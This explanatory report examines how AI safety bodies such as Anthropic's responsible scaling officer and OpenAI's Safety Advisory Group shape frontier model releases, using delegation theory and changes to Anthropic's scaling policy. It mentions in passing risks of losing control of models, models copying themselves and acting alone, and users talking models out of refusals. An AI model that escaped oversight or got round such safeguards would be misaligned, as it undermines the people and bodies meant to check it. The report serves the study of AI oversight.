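# How the Influence of AI Safety Bodies Has Changed Across Frontier Model Releases

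## What is a safety body, and what counts as influence over a release?

An AI safety body is a person, committee, team or outside organisation that assesses the risks of an AI model and advises or decides on its release. Release means making the model available outside the company that built it. This report covers frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, built by companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Developers and governments worry that these models could help people make biological weapons or break into computer systems, or that the companies could lose control of the models.

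Most of today's arrangements go back to 2023. In guidance from that year, the UK government described companies setting risk thresholds in advance, committing to specific protections at each threshold, and being ready to pause development or release if those protections were missing. Companies put such commitments into safety frameworks, their published policies on which risks they test for and what they do when a model is dangerous. A safety body runs the tests, judges the results and tells the company whether to go ahead. The commitments in a framework don't by themselves show how much the safety body's judgement affects the company's decision.

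### From training to release

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, sorts the company's safeguards into three stages: research, internal deployment and external deployment (release). A safety body can get involved at any stage, but it is probably more likely to change something early on, before the company has announced a release date.

Training a model produces intermediate versions, called checkpoints, which staff can test before training ends. METR, a non-profit that evaluates models, compared developers' safety policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared features it lists include testing during training, before deployment and after deployment, and a commitment to halt development if dangerous abilities appear before the protections are ready. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed an earlier check on its own work. Its *Towards safety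 cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model learns from rewards. The company was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

The company's own staff usually start using the model next. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, define internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. The model is already doing useful work, often with fewer safeguards than the version customers will get. Researchers may use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request, and may let it change code or launch training runs. According to the primer *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), the most advanced future systems will all be deployed internally first.

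Outsiders see very little of this stage because, unless the company discloses something, a model in internal use produces none of the user reports, press coverage and independent research that follow a release. Kwon and Casper also found gaps in the law. California and New York both passed acts in 2025 that mention internal use, but neither act defines the word "extensively", on which the duty depends, and neither gives the state an independent way to check what a company reports. In practice, a safety body at this stage is therefore nearly always one of the company's own.

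OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives the clearest account of the assessment before release. Automated tests show whether a model comes near a danger level that the company set in advance, such as the ability to help a novice make a known biological weapon. Staff put the results into a Capabilities Report. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI's own leaders, reads the report and either decides whether the model has crossed the level or asks for deeper study, which can include laboratory trials and outside testing. If the model has crossed the level, staff write a Safeguards Report on the protections and how well they work. The group then recommends release, requests more testing, or recommends different conditions. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision, which the board can reverse.

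For models at the highest danger level, Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whatever its release plans. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI put a model at that level for the first time. The steps above come from the April 2025 version of the framework, and Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version was on the way.

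Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to publish its main assessment, a Risk Report on its models, every three to six months. A new release does not by itself trigger a Risk Report, but the company must produce a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. It must also produce one within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Staff can use the model before that analysis is finished.

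### The kinds of safety body

Some safety bodies are part of the company. A company officer is an employee who is personally responsible for the company's safety framework and answers to management. The best-known example is Anthropic's responsible scaling officer. An internal advisory group is a panel of staff that reviews test results and makes recommendations. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group answers to the leadership it advises, which appoints its members for one-year terms and picks its chair. A board committee, such as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, consists of company directors and answers to the full board.

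Other safety bodies are outside the developer. An outside evaluator, such as METR, is a separate organisation that tests models or reviews a company's reasoning. It answers to its own management and funders, but it depends on the developer for access, and the developer can often choose whether to invite it. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, OpenAI wrote that it "may solicit" input from external experts. A government institute, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, is a public body that tests models and answers to a government department. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI called for stronger public institutions to carry out evaluations before release.

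Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust fits none of these descriptions neatly. It is a group of trustees, separate from management, that helps choose the company's directors.

### Formal and real authority

A body with no right to decide can still control a decision if it has better information than those who hold that right. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997), which gives this standard economic explanation, defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions.

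Their model has a principal, who owns the decision, and an agent, who works for the principal. Several projects are possible. At the outset they all look alike, and at least one would be a disaster. The principal investigates and learns what each project is worth with probability E. The agent does the same with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort. What follows depends on who has learned what:

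- If the principal knows the facts, she picks the project she likes best, whatever the agent proposes.
- If only the agent knows them, he proposes the project he likes best, and she accepts it. Choosing blindly could end in disaster, and his favourite has a fair chance of suiting her as well.
- If neither knows, nothing happens.

The agent therefore gets his way with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a chief executive has a 20 per cent chance (E) of working out alone whether a model is dangerous, and the safety team has a 90 per cent chance (e). The team then determines the outcome in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72 per cent of cases, even though it has no right to decide. If the chief executive studies the question harder and E rises to 70 per cent, the team's share falls to 27 per cent. In the model it would fall further, because an agent who expects to be overruled puts less work into finding out.

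The principal's expected gain is E × B + (1 − E) × e × α × B, minus the cost of her own effort. B is the value of her favourite project, and α (between 0 and 1) measures how closely the agent's wishes match hers. The closer α is to 0, the more she loses by trusting him and the more reason she has to investigate for herself.

Aghion and Tirole also explain what makes a principal investigate less. A principal with many agents to supervise has less attention for each. Urgency also reduces checking, because when a product will soon be obsolete, each week of checking uses up a larger part of its useful life. The principal then checks briefly or not at all. They observe that company directors who first get involved when the documents arrive usually have to rubber-stamp them.

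That observation matters for safety bodies because they can be either the agent or the principal. An advisory team that knows more than the chief executive is the agent, and has the advantage of better information. A board committee with power over a release is closer to the principal, but the people who know the model best are the ones who want to release it. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent board committee, it wrote that company leadership would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. Such a committee has formal power over releases but depends on management for the facts.

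A formal right can even reduce the information its holder receives. In the model, an agent whose interests differ sharply from the principal's does better by withholding information, because a principal who learns more will overrule him more often. Developers who expect a committee to stop their release have the same reason to tell it less.

Aghion and Tirole's model fits a release imperfectly. Its principal loses only the project itself by waiting, and she would never start one without information. A chief executive deciding on a release knows quite well what the revenue would be and what competitors are about to launch, and may go ahead while ignorant of the danger. A safety body's superior knowledge therefore gives it control only if the decision-maker believes that a release against its advice could turn out badly. Aghion and Tirole also concentrate on a single decision and only sketch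 what reputation adds, which is a question for models of repeated interaction.

### A scale of influence

Written powers differ in how hard they make it for a company to release a model against a safety body's wishes. Six levels cover most of the range.

| Step | What the body can do | A written example |
|---|---|---|
| Being informed | It receives results or decisions; nobody has to ask its opinion | Anthropic's board and trust receive each Risk Report after the chief executive and the responsible scaling officer have approved it |
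| Being consulted | It gives its view before the decision, and the decision-maker may ignore it | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends, and the leadership decides |
| Being able to publish | It can tell the public what it found without the company's consent | Anthropic's external reviewers may publish anything except confidential information |
| Having to approve | The procedure requires its signature, though someone higher up may settle a disagreement | Anthropic's board and trust must approve a Risk Report if the case for going ahead rests largely on the risks that other companies' models already pose |
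| Being able to delay | It can postpone a release against management's wishes until the company has dealt with its concerns | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has this power "along with the full board" |
| Being able to block | It can refuse for good, and nobody in the company can overrule it | OpenAI's full board may reverse the leadership's decision |

The steps are only roughly in order, since an evaluator that can publish its findings may influence a company more than an officer whose sign-off is routine. A body can also be on several steps at once, or on different steps for different models.

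In an update on its voluntary commitments, OpenAI (2025) said the committee had the authority to delay a release but did not mention the full board, so it is unclear whether the committee could use that power alone. The advisory group's limits are much clearer. Under OpenAI's framework, the leadership can decide without the group's participation, and the group cannot "filibuster", meaning it cannot hold up a release by withholding its advice.

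### Signs of influence, and what they miss

Real authority isn't recorded in documents, so Aghion and Tirole suggested looking for it indirectly, by giving people questionnaires, seeing whom decisions benefit, counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, and finding out whom people try to win over. For safety bodies, outsiders can see five signs of real authority at least some of the time.

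The first thing to look at is the testing window, which runs from a tester's first access until the model's release. A body that has a model for six weeks can learn more than one that has it for three days. But six weeks with an early checkpoint may reveal little about the final model, and a few days may be enough if the tests are automated and the testers know the model's predecessor well.

Access means what the body can examine. A tester who gets only the customer version, which refuses some requests, may never learn what the model can do when it doesn't refuse. OpenAI's framework therefore calls for testing a version that almost never refuses. Good access means a body could find a problem, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the finding.

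It is easy to check whether a contract lets an evaluator publish freely, but hard to check whether the evaluator does so in practice. An evaluator that hopes for another invitation may soften its report. Anthropic acknowledges this danger in its policy, under which reviewers should not depend on Anthropic and similar companies for their revenue and reputation. Timing also matters, because Anthropic asks reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days of receiving a Risk Report, and a model that the report covers may already be on sale.

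A count of recorded holds, meaning decisions to postpone, restrict or block a release on safety grounds, needs correcting before it is used to measure influence, even though holds look like the most direct evidence. Aghion and Tirole explain why. People who expect to lose do not raise objections, so a weak body can go years without being overruled. A strong body may also record no holds, because developers fix problems before it has to object.

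Staff numbers show how much work a safety body can do, but not whether anyone senior listens to it. Even whether a body still exists can be disputed. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, while OpenAI maintained that the team still existed.

### How a body can gain a right and lose control

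Suppose a company releases two models a year and its safety team can only advise. Twelve people spend six weeks running their own tests on the first model. The chief executive has little time for the subject and perhaps a 10 per cent chance of judging the danger without help, while the team has an 80 per cent chance. By Aghion and Tirole's formula, the team's judgement settles the question when the chief executive can't judge the danger alone and the team can, which is 0.9 × 0.8 = 72 per cent of cases. The team finds that users can easily talk the model out of its refusals, and the chief executive postpones the release by three weeks.

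The next year the board gives the head of the safety team a written right to approve every release. On the scale of influence, the team has moved up from being consulted to having its approval required. That year the company also goes from two releases a year to eight. The team shrinks to eight people, who get each model for five days, and the product group now writes the test report. The head of safety has perhaps a 20 per cent chance of learning independently whether a model is dangerous. The rest of the time she has only the product group's report and no evidence against it, so she approves the release.

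Her own judgement now settles 20 per cent of cases, whereas the team's advice used to settle 72 per cent. The company's second-year records contain eight approvals and no holds, just as they would if a well-informed team had found all eight models safe.

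## How does the theory of repeated delegation explain discretion that grows or shrinks?

A company that overrules its safety team on one AI model will want the team's honest advice on the next. Economists study such relationships with models of repeated delegation, in which a principal keeps choosing how much to let a better-informed agent decide. The agent's discretion is the range of decisions the principal lets him make without overruling him. Economists built these models with managers, investment budgets and hiring in mind, so applying the results to AI safety bodies is an interpretation. The safety examples below use invented numbers.

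### A single decision

In the basic delegation problem, the principal faces an informed but biased agent and can't pay him according to what he decides. She can only fix the set of actions he may choose from. *The Theory Of Optimal Delegation With An Application To Tariff Caps* (Amador and Bagwell, 2011) treats this problem in general form.

Suppose a company can delay a release by zero to ten weeks. The right delay depends on how dangerous the model is, and only the safety team knows that. The team always wants one week more than the company would want with the same information, perhaps because people blame a safety team for a disaster but don't thank it for a successful launch. Before the tests, every delay in the range is equally likely to be right. The company's penalty is the square of its error, so a delay that is two weeks off is four times as bad as one that is one week off.

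Alonso and Matouschek (2007), in *Relational delegation*, analyse this kind of problem for an investment budget, and an earlier draft, Alonso and Matouschek (2004), gives the formulas. With the numbers above they produce these results:

| Arrangement | What happens | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| The company ignores the team | It always delays by five weeks | 8.3 |
| The team advises and the company promises nothing | The company learns only whether the right delay is under or over three weeks, and waits 1.5 or 6.5 weeks | 3.1 |
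| The team decides | Every delay is one week too long | 1.0 |
| The team decides, up to a limit of nine weeks | Delays are a week too long until the limit applies | 0.87 |

Plain advice works poorly because the company can't trust the team's exact figure. If the company subtracts a week from every request, the team adds a week to compensate, and the exact figures become uninformative. Crawford and Sobel showed in 1982 that only rough categories can be communicated credibly in this situation. The company does better by letting the team have its extra week, because it then gets the team's information.

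A nine-week limit improves on that. When the right delay is more than eight weeks, the team asks for the full nine, which is correct on average for those cases. If the team's bias grows from one week to three, the best limit falls from nine weeks to seven. At a bias of five weeks or more, the company does just as well deciding alone. The team therefore gets more discretion when its aims are closer to the company's, even if its knowledge stays the same.

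### Authority on loan

The limit works only if the company keeps its word. When the team asks for five weeks, the company can work out that four would be enough and release a week early. *Informal Authority in Organizations* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1999) starts from the assertion that a boss can always overturn a subordinate's decision, whatever she has promised, so formal authority stays at the top. She can still delegate informally, but the decision rights are then, in the paper's phrase, "loaned, not owned". Such delegation rests on a relational contract, an understanding that no court enforces and that lasts only while both sides gain from it.

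Alonso and Matouschek work out when the loan is safe. Their principal stays in business indefinitely and meets a new agent each period. After every decision, everyone learns what the right decision would have been. If she ever breaks her word, later agents give her only the rough advice they would give to someone who promises nothing. She therefore keeps her word when

gain from overruling once ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × benefit per period of being trusted.

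The symbol δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight the company puts on the next period relative to this one. In the example, overruling the team gains the company at most 1, while being trusted reduces its average penalty from 3.1 to 0.87, a benefit of about 2.2 per release. Even a fairly impatient company will therefore keep its promise not to overrule the team, as long as δ is at least about 0.31.

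Alonso and Matouschek find that a principal who is too impatient for that does best with a short menu of fixed options. In their example, a dean lets a department make either two junior job offers or one senior one, but not adjust the mix after seeing the candidates. Similarly, a company that doubts it will survive the year might let its safety team choose between releasing now and waiting exactly four weeks. Giving up formal authority permanently, which they call outsourcing, can be worthwhile only when the principal's promises are not very credible. They also find that adding a limit always improves on full discretion within an informal arrangement.

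Past behaviour does not affect how much discretion these agents get. Each agent is new, and the truth comes out after every decision, so the principal has no record to reward or punish. The agents' discretion changes only if conditions change, for instance if their bias grows or the principal becomes less patient. On this account, a safety body that loses influence may have done nothing wrong.

### How an agent earns and loses discretion

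Li, Matouschek and Powell (2017), in *Power dynamics in organizations*, keep the same agent throughout and never let the principal see what he knew. Each period runs as follows:

1. The agent learns which projects are available. His own favourite always is. The principal's favourite is available with probability p, and only he knows whether it is.
2. He recommends a project.
3. The principal accepts it or chooses a default project that is worth nothing to either of them.
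4. Both decide whether to put effort into carrying the project out. If either refuses, the project fails, which gives each of them a way to punish a broken promise.

The principal and the agent each get a large payoff B from their own favourite option and a smaller payoff b from the other's. When the agent recommends his own favourite, the principal can't tell whether he was being selfish or had no alternative. She has no money to reward him with, so she rewards him with future discretion.

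The proofs in the paper's online appendix to *Power Dynamics in Organizations* track one number, u, the average payoff per period that the agent can expect from now on. It works like an account balance. The principal owes him u in total, so whatever he takes today comes off what she owes him later:

u = (1 − δ) × today's payoff + δ × tomorrow's promise.

Suppose B = 2, b = 1, p = 0.4 and δ = 0.9, and the promise stands at 1.5. If the agent recommends the principal's favourite, he gets 1 today and his promise rises to (1.5 − 0.1)/0.9, or about 1.56. If he recommends his own, he gets 2 today and his promise falls to (1.5 − 0.2)/0.9, or about 1.44. Both choices are worth the same to him overall, so he has no reason to hide the principal's favourite when it is available.

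This phase, which Li and colleagues call cooperative empowerment, doesn't last. With these numbers, it covers promises between 1 and 1.9. If the agent recommended the principal's favourite six times in a row, the promise would rise from 1.5 to 1.94. A public lottery would then either return the promise to 1.9 or, with a probability of about 41 per cent, give the agent full freedom permanently. If he instead recommended his own favourite seven times in a row, the promise would fall to about 0.95, and a lottery would decide whether he permanently lost most of his freedom.

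The relationship can settle in three ways:

- Under unrestricted empowerment, the agent chooses his own favourite every time and the principal accepts it.
- Under restricted empowerment, she accepts only her own favourite and otherwise chooses the default.
- Under centralisation, she chooses the default every time and his advice no longer matters.

Kellogg Insight's *How the Wrong Team Can End Up with Too Much Power* (2017) describes two possible end states, full discretion and zero discretion, but omits restricted empowerment. Centralisation never happens with the numbers above, but it can when the two sides care less about the future.

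The permanence follows from how promises motivate people. The prospect of freedom affects every choice the agent makes until he gets it, after which it gives him no further reason to cooperate. The principal therefore delays both rewards and punishments for as long as she can. The reward she owes him grows in the meantime, until only permanent freedom is enough. Powell told Kellogg Insight that the best approach is to "backload their rewards as much as possible".

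An agent who never lies can still lose his discretion. In the optimal arrangement, he recommends the principal's preferred option whenever it is available, and she knows this. She still reduces the future discretion she promises him after a recommendation that looks selfish, because otherwise he would start lying. Whether his discretion grows or shrinks over time depends largely on luck in the early periods.

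An earlier draft, *The Burden of Past Promises* (2014), shows that discretion builds up and is lost slowly only when the relationship is repeated, the principal can't see which projects are available, and she can't reward good decisions with money. If the two sides meet only once, she doesn't delegate at all. If she can see the available projects and both sides are patient enough, she delegates from the start and never has to punish the agent. The same happens if she can pay him a bonus each time he chooses her favourite project.

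The draft also shows that performance declines over time even if the agent behaves well, because once the principal has given him permanent freedom, she no longer benefits from what he knows. She may even pass up a new opportunity that everyone can see. Kellogg Insight gives the example of the retailer Sears, which kept its loss-making catalogue for years after analysts had told it to stop. The catalogue division had earned so much power in better times that management couldn't overrule it.

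### A safety body's standing

A release on schedule is the closest match for the principal's favourite project. The safety body knows whether the model is safe enough to release on time, but the company doesn't. When the body clears the model, the company gets what it wanted and the body's standing rises. When the body asks for a hold, the company often can't tell whether the model was dangerous or the body was too cautious. If engineers fix the problem during the hold, nothing bad happens afterwards, just as if there had been no problem. Such a hold lowers the body's standing even when the body was right to ask for it.

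This means that if several models in a row are dangerous, an honest safety body will ask for several holds and lose influence just when the company most needs its judgement.

A hold that the company can check shouldn't reduce the safety body's discretion, because the principal in the draft has no need to punish a decision she can see was justified. A body that can reproduce a dangerous result in front of the chief executive, or get an outside tester to confirm it, is in a much better position than one that asks the chief executive to trust its judgement.

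After a model is released, millions of users test the decision to clear it, and a bad mistake may become public within days. Nobody tests a decision to hold a model this way, a difference that Li and colleagues leave out. This gives a safety body a reason to prefer delay, and it also means that one disastrous clearance could destroy the standing that many good ones had built.

Another difference is that AI companies have plenty of money. But the bonus in the draft rewards the agent for choosing what the principal prefers. Under that scheme, a safety team would be paid for each model it clears, which would be hard to defend in public and would encourage the team to clear dangerous models. Future influence is probably a more realistic reward.

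### Rewards that don't last

*Repeated delegation* (Lipnowski and Ramos, 2020) reaches a gloomier conclusion about agents with good records. In each period of the model, the principal either freezes spending or lets the agent decide whether to adopt a project. The agent can tell good projects from bad ones but would like to adopt them all. The principal rewards him for passing up bad projects now by letting him adopt some later. So far, as in Li and colleagues' account, restraint earns the agent future freedom.

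But Lipnowski and Ramos's principal can't commit to rewarding the agent indefinitely. The best arrangement is a two-phase budget that becomes stricter over time, so the agent can't secure permanent freedom through good behaviour. An earlier version, Lipnowski and Ramos (2018), describes this loss of autonomy as "inevitable" and compares it to a maturing organisation earning less revenue but at a higher yield.

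The two models probably differ because the principal's payoff from a completely free agent differs. In Li and colleagues' model, the agent's favourite project still gives her b, while the default gives her nothing, so she has no reason to restrict him. In the other model, she loses money when he adopts every project, so she would rather freeze spending than let him continue.

A safety body could be in either position. If it asks for an extra week of testing before every release, the company may be able to tolerate that for years, and the body could become entrenched. If it would block most releases when left to itself, the company can't give it that much discretion for long. In that case, Lipnowski and Ramos's model seems the better guide, and even a body that has used its power sparingly should expect to lose some of it.

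The roles are reversed when a board committee, as principal, must approve a release that managers want. Wenhao Li's *Full Discretion is Inevitable* (2023) studies such a principal, who must agree with an agent on one project and can't commit to her future restrictions. Only the agent knows which projects are feasible. Each period, the principal announces which projects she will allow. The agent either picks one, which ends the game, or stays silent, and the game continues for another period.

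Suppose the committee allows only a release with strong safeguards, worth 6 to management, and management prefers a release with weak ones, worth 8. Management can keep quiet and let the committee conclude that the strong safeguards can't be built. If the committee is about to give in, management does better by waiting one more period whenever its own discount factor δ is above 6/8, or 0.75. A committee that gives in quickly therefore gets no compromise, while one that holds out through a long silence comes to believe that an agreement is unlikely and eventually gives in. Wenhao Li proves that when the agent is patient enough, the principal allows everything at the start in the only equilibrium.

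A principal who could commit herself in advance would do much better. If she is patient, she can get close to her ideal result by committing to a schedule for relaxing the restrictions very slowly. A safety committee would do this by publishing its conditions before it sees the model and making them hard to change.

Competition can strengthen a committee whose approval the company really needs. If a rival's launch reduces management's δ to 0.7, waiting for the weaker safeguards is worth only 0.7 × 8 = 5.6, so management would rather accept the stronger ones now and get 6. The same pressure weakens an advisory body, because the company can save time by ignoring it.

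### When a company honours a hold

Most safety bodies can only advise, so what matters for them is whether the company accepts a hold that it would rather refuse. A simplified version of Alonso and Matouschek's condition gives the answer. Let D be the cost of honouring the hold, after subtracting whatever harm the company itself expects the hold to prevent. Let v be the value per release of having an adviser whose word the company can rely on. If overruling the adviser destroys the relationship, the company loses v on the next release, on the one after that, and so on. Counted from today, those losses add up to

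δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = v·δ/(1 − δ).

The company honours the hold if D is no larger than this sum. With amounts in millions of dollars:

| Cost of the hold (D) | Value of the adviser per release (v) | Weight on the next release (δ) | Value of the relationship | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | Honoured |
| 10 | 2 | 0.8 | 8 | Overruled |
| 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | Overruled |
| 20 | 3 | 0.9 | 27 | Honoured |

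In the first two rows, the adviser and the hold are the same, and a modest change in how much the company cares about its next release determines whether the hold succeeds. In the third row, a rival is about to launch, so each week of delay loses more customers and the cost of the hold doubles from 10 to 20. The company now overrules the adviser, even though it values the adviser as much as before. In the last row, the adviser has become more valuable, perhaps because customers or regulators pay attention to its approval, and the company honours even the more expensive hold.

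The cost D also depends on how likely the company thinks a hold is to prevent a loss. Suppose a hold would cost 14 in lost sales. If the chief executive thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that the hold will prevent a loss of 20, D is 14 − 4 = 10. If she thinks the chance is 70 per cent, D is zero and she would accept the hold even without considering the future. The relationship therefore matters most when the safety body is worried and the company isn't convinced.

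A company has less reason to listen to its safety staff if it can easily replace them. The sum assumes that trust never comes back, so with v at 2 and δ at 0.9, the company loses 18 by overruling the team. If it can hire a new team and restore a working relationship after five releases, it loses only 7.4. That is less than the 10 it would lose by accepting the hold, so it would overrule the team.

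More frequent releases can raise or lower the value of the company's relationship with its adviser. Suppose the company weights next year at 0.8 of this year, and the adviser's value per release is 2. With one release a year, δ is 0.8 and the relationship is worth 8. With four releases a year, the next release is three months away, so δ rises to about 0.95 and the relationship is worth about 35. But if each release is a smaller step and the adviser's value per release falls to 0.5, the relationship is worth only about 9.

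### Predictions

These models lead to five predictions that could be checked against the record of releases:

1. A safety body's influence follows its own record. After several clearances without a serious problem, the company gives it more say over the next release, and after several holds that nobody could verify, it gets less. This follows from Li and colleagues' model.
2. Evidence protects a safety body's standing. A body that shows the company a repeatable test result, or has an outsider confirm it, keeps its influence after a hold. One that relies on its own judgement loses some, even if both were right.
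3. Companies honour cheap holds and overrule expensive ones. The same body gets its way less often when a competitor is about to launch or when the company's survival is in doubt.
4. If conditions matter more than history, as in Alonso and Matouschek's model, safety bodies at competing companies gain or lose influence at about the same time, whatever their individual records. If history matters more, bodies that started with similar powers drift apart, and the first few releases largely determine which of them end up strong.
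5. Influence eventually stops moving back and forth. In Li and colleagues' model, it settles at a high or low level and stays there even when public evidence suggests that the company should change it. In Lipnowski and Ramos's model, it declines in the long run even for a body with a good record.

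## How has the authority of Anthropic's responsible scaling officer changed?

The responsible scaling officer is the employee in charge of Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Since the policy's second version, in October 2024, the officer and the chief executive have jointly approved major releases, and the five versions Anthropic published in 2026 kept that arrangement. But the two now apply a very different standard. Until February 2026, the company had publicly promised to hold back any model it couldn't adequately protect, so an officer who thought the protections too weak could point to that promise. Now they weigh a model's risks against its benefits and may consider how dangerous competitors' models are.

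### The written duties

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level described a set of dangerous abilities and the protections a model with them would need. ASL-2 covered the models of the time. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves and operate alone. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever a model needed protections that were not yet in place. In a footnote, it ruled out using other companies' dangerous models as an excuse for its own.

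The board approved this version. Anthropic announced that the board would also have to approve any changes, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

Version 2.0 expanded the officer's duties a year later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists them in full, and the list probably dates from October 2024 because versions 2.1 and 2.2 changed only danger thresholds and security requirements. When a new model was notably more capable than the last fully assessed model, staff had to argue in a Capability Report that it was still well short of the next threshold. If they couldn't, Anthropic would treat the model as having crossed the threshold, and staff would describe the stronger protections in a Safeguards Report. The chief executive and the officer made the final decision on both reports.

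The officer could also take some actions alone, such as ordering a full assessment of any model or limiting further training of a model just below a threshold. Where the policy was ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the officer or the chief executive.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced these rules in February, and *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July.

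| | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves a release | The chief executive and the officer | The chief executive and the officer; the board and the trust must also approve the Risk Report if the case rests largely on rivals' risk | As in 3.0 |
| Who is only told | The board and the trust, before the release goes ahead | The board and the trust, after the approval | As in 3.0, with regular briefings for the trust |
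| Who can change the policy | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the officer, after consulting the trust | As in 2.2 | As in 2.2 |
| Who receives reports of breaches | The officer, or board members if the report concerns the officer | The officer and at least one executive who doesn't report to the officer; a board member if the report concerns the officer | As in 3.0 |
| Who chooses outside reviewers of the risk assessment | No formal outside review | Anthropic, after consulting the board and the trust | Anthropic, with the trust's approval |

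Under version 2.2 of the policy, the chief executive and the officer had to share their decision with the board and the trust "before moving forward". Since version 3.0, they approve a Risk Report first and share it "promptly" afterwards. Directors who learn of a decision only after the model is on sale would have to ask for its withdrawal, rather than object before its release. The newer duty also applies only to Risk Reports, which Anthropic doesn't write for every release, so the policy doesn't require it to tell the board before releasing a model between reports.

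Anthropic also narrowed the description of the job. In version 2.2, the officer was "responsible for reducing catastrophic risk", mainly by making the policy work. From version 3.0 on, the officer is responsible for implementing the policy. The older description gave the officer a reason to object to a dangerous release even if the policy permitted it, and the newer one arguably doesn't.

The officer has also lost control over reports of breaches. Under version 2.2, staff reported breaches to the officer, who then told the board about the substantial ones. Staff can now go to another executive, and the board gets quarterly updates on every report, including those that Anthropic couldn't substantiate. According to Anthropic's (2026) online log of policy changes, employees can now also make informal inquiries about possible violations. These changes make sense as a check on an officer who helps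 make release decisions and might prefer to play down a breach.

Neither version 2.2 nor version 3.4 contains a procedure for a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Read literally, both versions require the approval of both people, which gives the officer a veto. But neither version specifies who appoints the officer, and neither protects the officer from dismissal, so a chief executive might replace an officer who refused to approve. On the scale of influence in the first section, the officer is at "having to approve", some way short of "being able to block".

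### Founders in the post

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, was the responsible scaling officer until October 2024. Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the company's chief science officer, then took over, while McCandlish stayed on as chief technology officer. Anthropic was also looking for a head of responsible scaling at the time.

There are good reasons to give the job to a founder. As chief science officer, Kaplan can judge a model's abilities without relying on the product teams, and a chief executive can't easily ignore or dismiss a co-founder. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Kaplan is likely to work out the facts for himself, so he is less likely than a compliance officer from outside to sign off without scrutiny.

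The drawback is that he helps run the research that produces the models. A hold would delay his own side of the company, and it has become more expensive for shareholders since Anthropic went public in November 2026. The company raised more than $81 billion at an initial valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Anthropic bars its outside reviewers from having any financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with anyone there, a standard that a co-founder who owns shares couldn't meet.

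Under the delegation models, a chief executive can safely give more discretion to an officer who has the same goals, which favours a co-founder. But that officer will refuse only the releases that the chief executive would also have refused with the same information, so he adds knowledge but very little independent restraint.

### How the role worked before 2026

In October 2024 Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and disclosed four shortfalls:

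- Staff had finished the latest round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- They had replaced the placeholder tasks in the test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which arguably required an update.
- Some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers.
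- In one area, the tests weren't explicitly designed to leave the required safety margin, under which a model had to remain below the danger level even after a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic concluded that all four lapses posed minimal risk. To its credit, the company checked compliance closely enough to notice a three-day delay. Its remedies were mixed. It began to track the missing test techniques systematically, but it also extended the deadline from three months to six and dropped the fixed safety margin.

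Anthropic's reasons were plausible. The short deadline had led teams to test often at the expense of testing well, and nobody could measure the margin with confidence. Still, the officer is responsible for compliance and also proposes changes to the policy, and so can respond to a breach either by enforcing the rule or by having it changed.

A bigger test came on 22 May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections, which it had never used before. The company could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help a novice make biological or similar weapons. It hadn't established that the model could do so, but its policy required it to act as though the model had crossed the threshold. The protections included classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous requests and answers, and stronger security against theft of the model.

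It isn't publicly known whether the officer had to insist on these protections or whether everyone at Anthropic agreed. The answer matters less with a rule this clear, because the officer didn't have to convince anyone that the danger was real. The theory in the previous section predicts that a safety body loses standing when it asks for a burdensome precaution that nobody can verify. The ASL rule put the burden of proof on those who wanted weaker protections, so uncertainty favoured the officer.

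Even so, Anthropic had changed the standard eight days earlier, when version 2.2 took effect on 14 May. It removed sophisticated insiders from the thieves ASL-3 security had to protect against. These are employees who have, or can request, access to systems that process a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anthropic argued that the main danger came from large numbers of people getting round a model's safeguards, and that the few employees who could steal a model made little difference. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the timing is harder to defend, because the company relaxed its standard just before it first had to meet it. The officer and the chief executive propose such changes.

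### What version 3 changed

By early 2026 Anthropic was finding its own thresholds hard to apply. On 10 February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't yet fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and depended on assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a complete rewrite.

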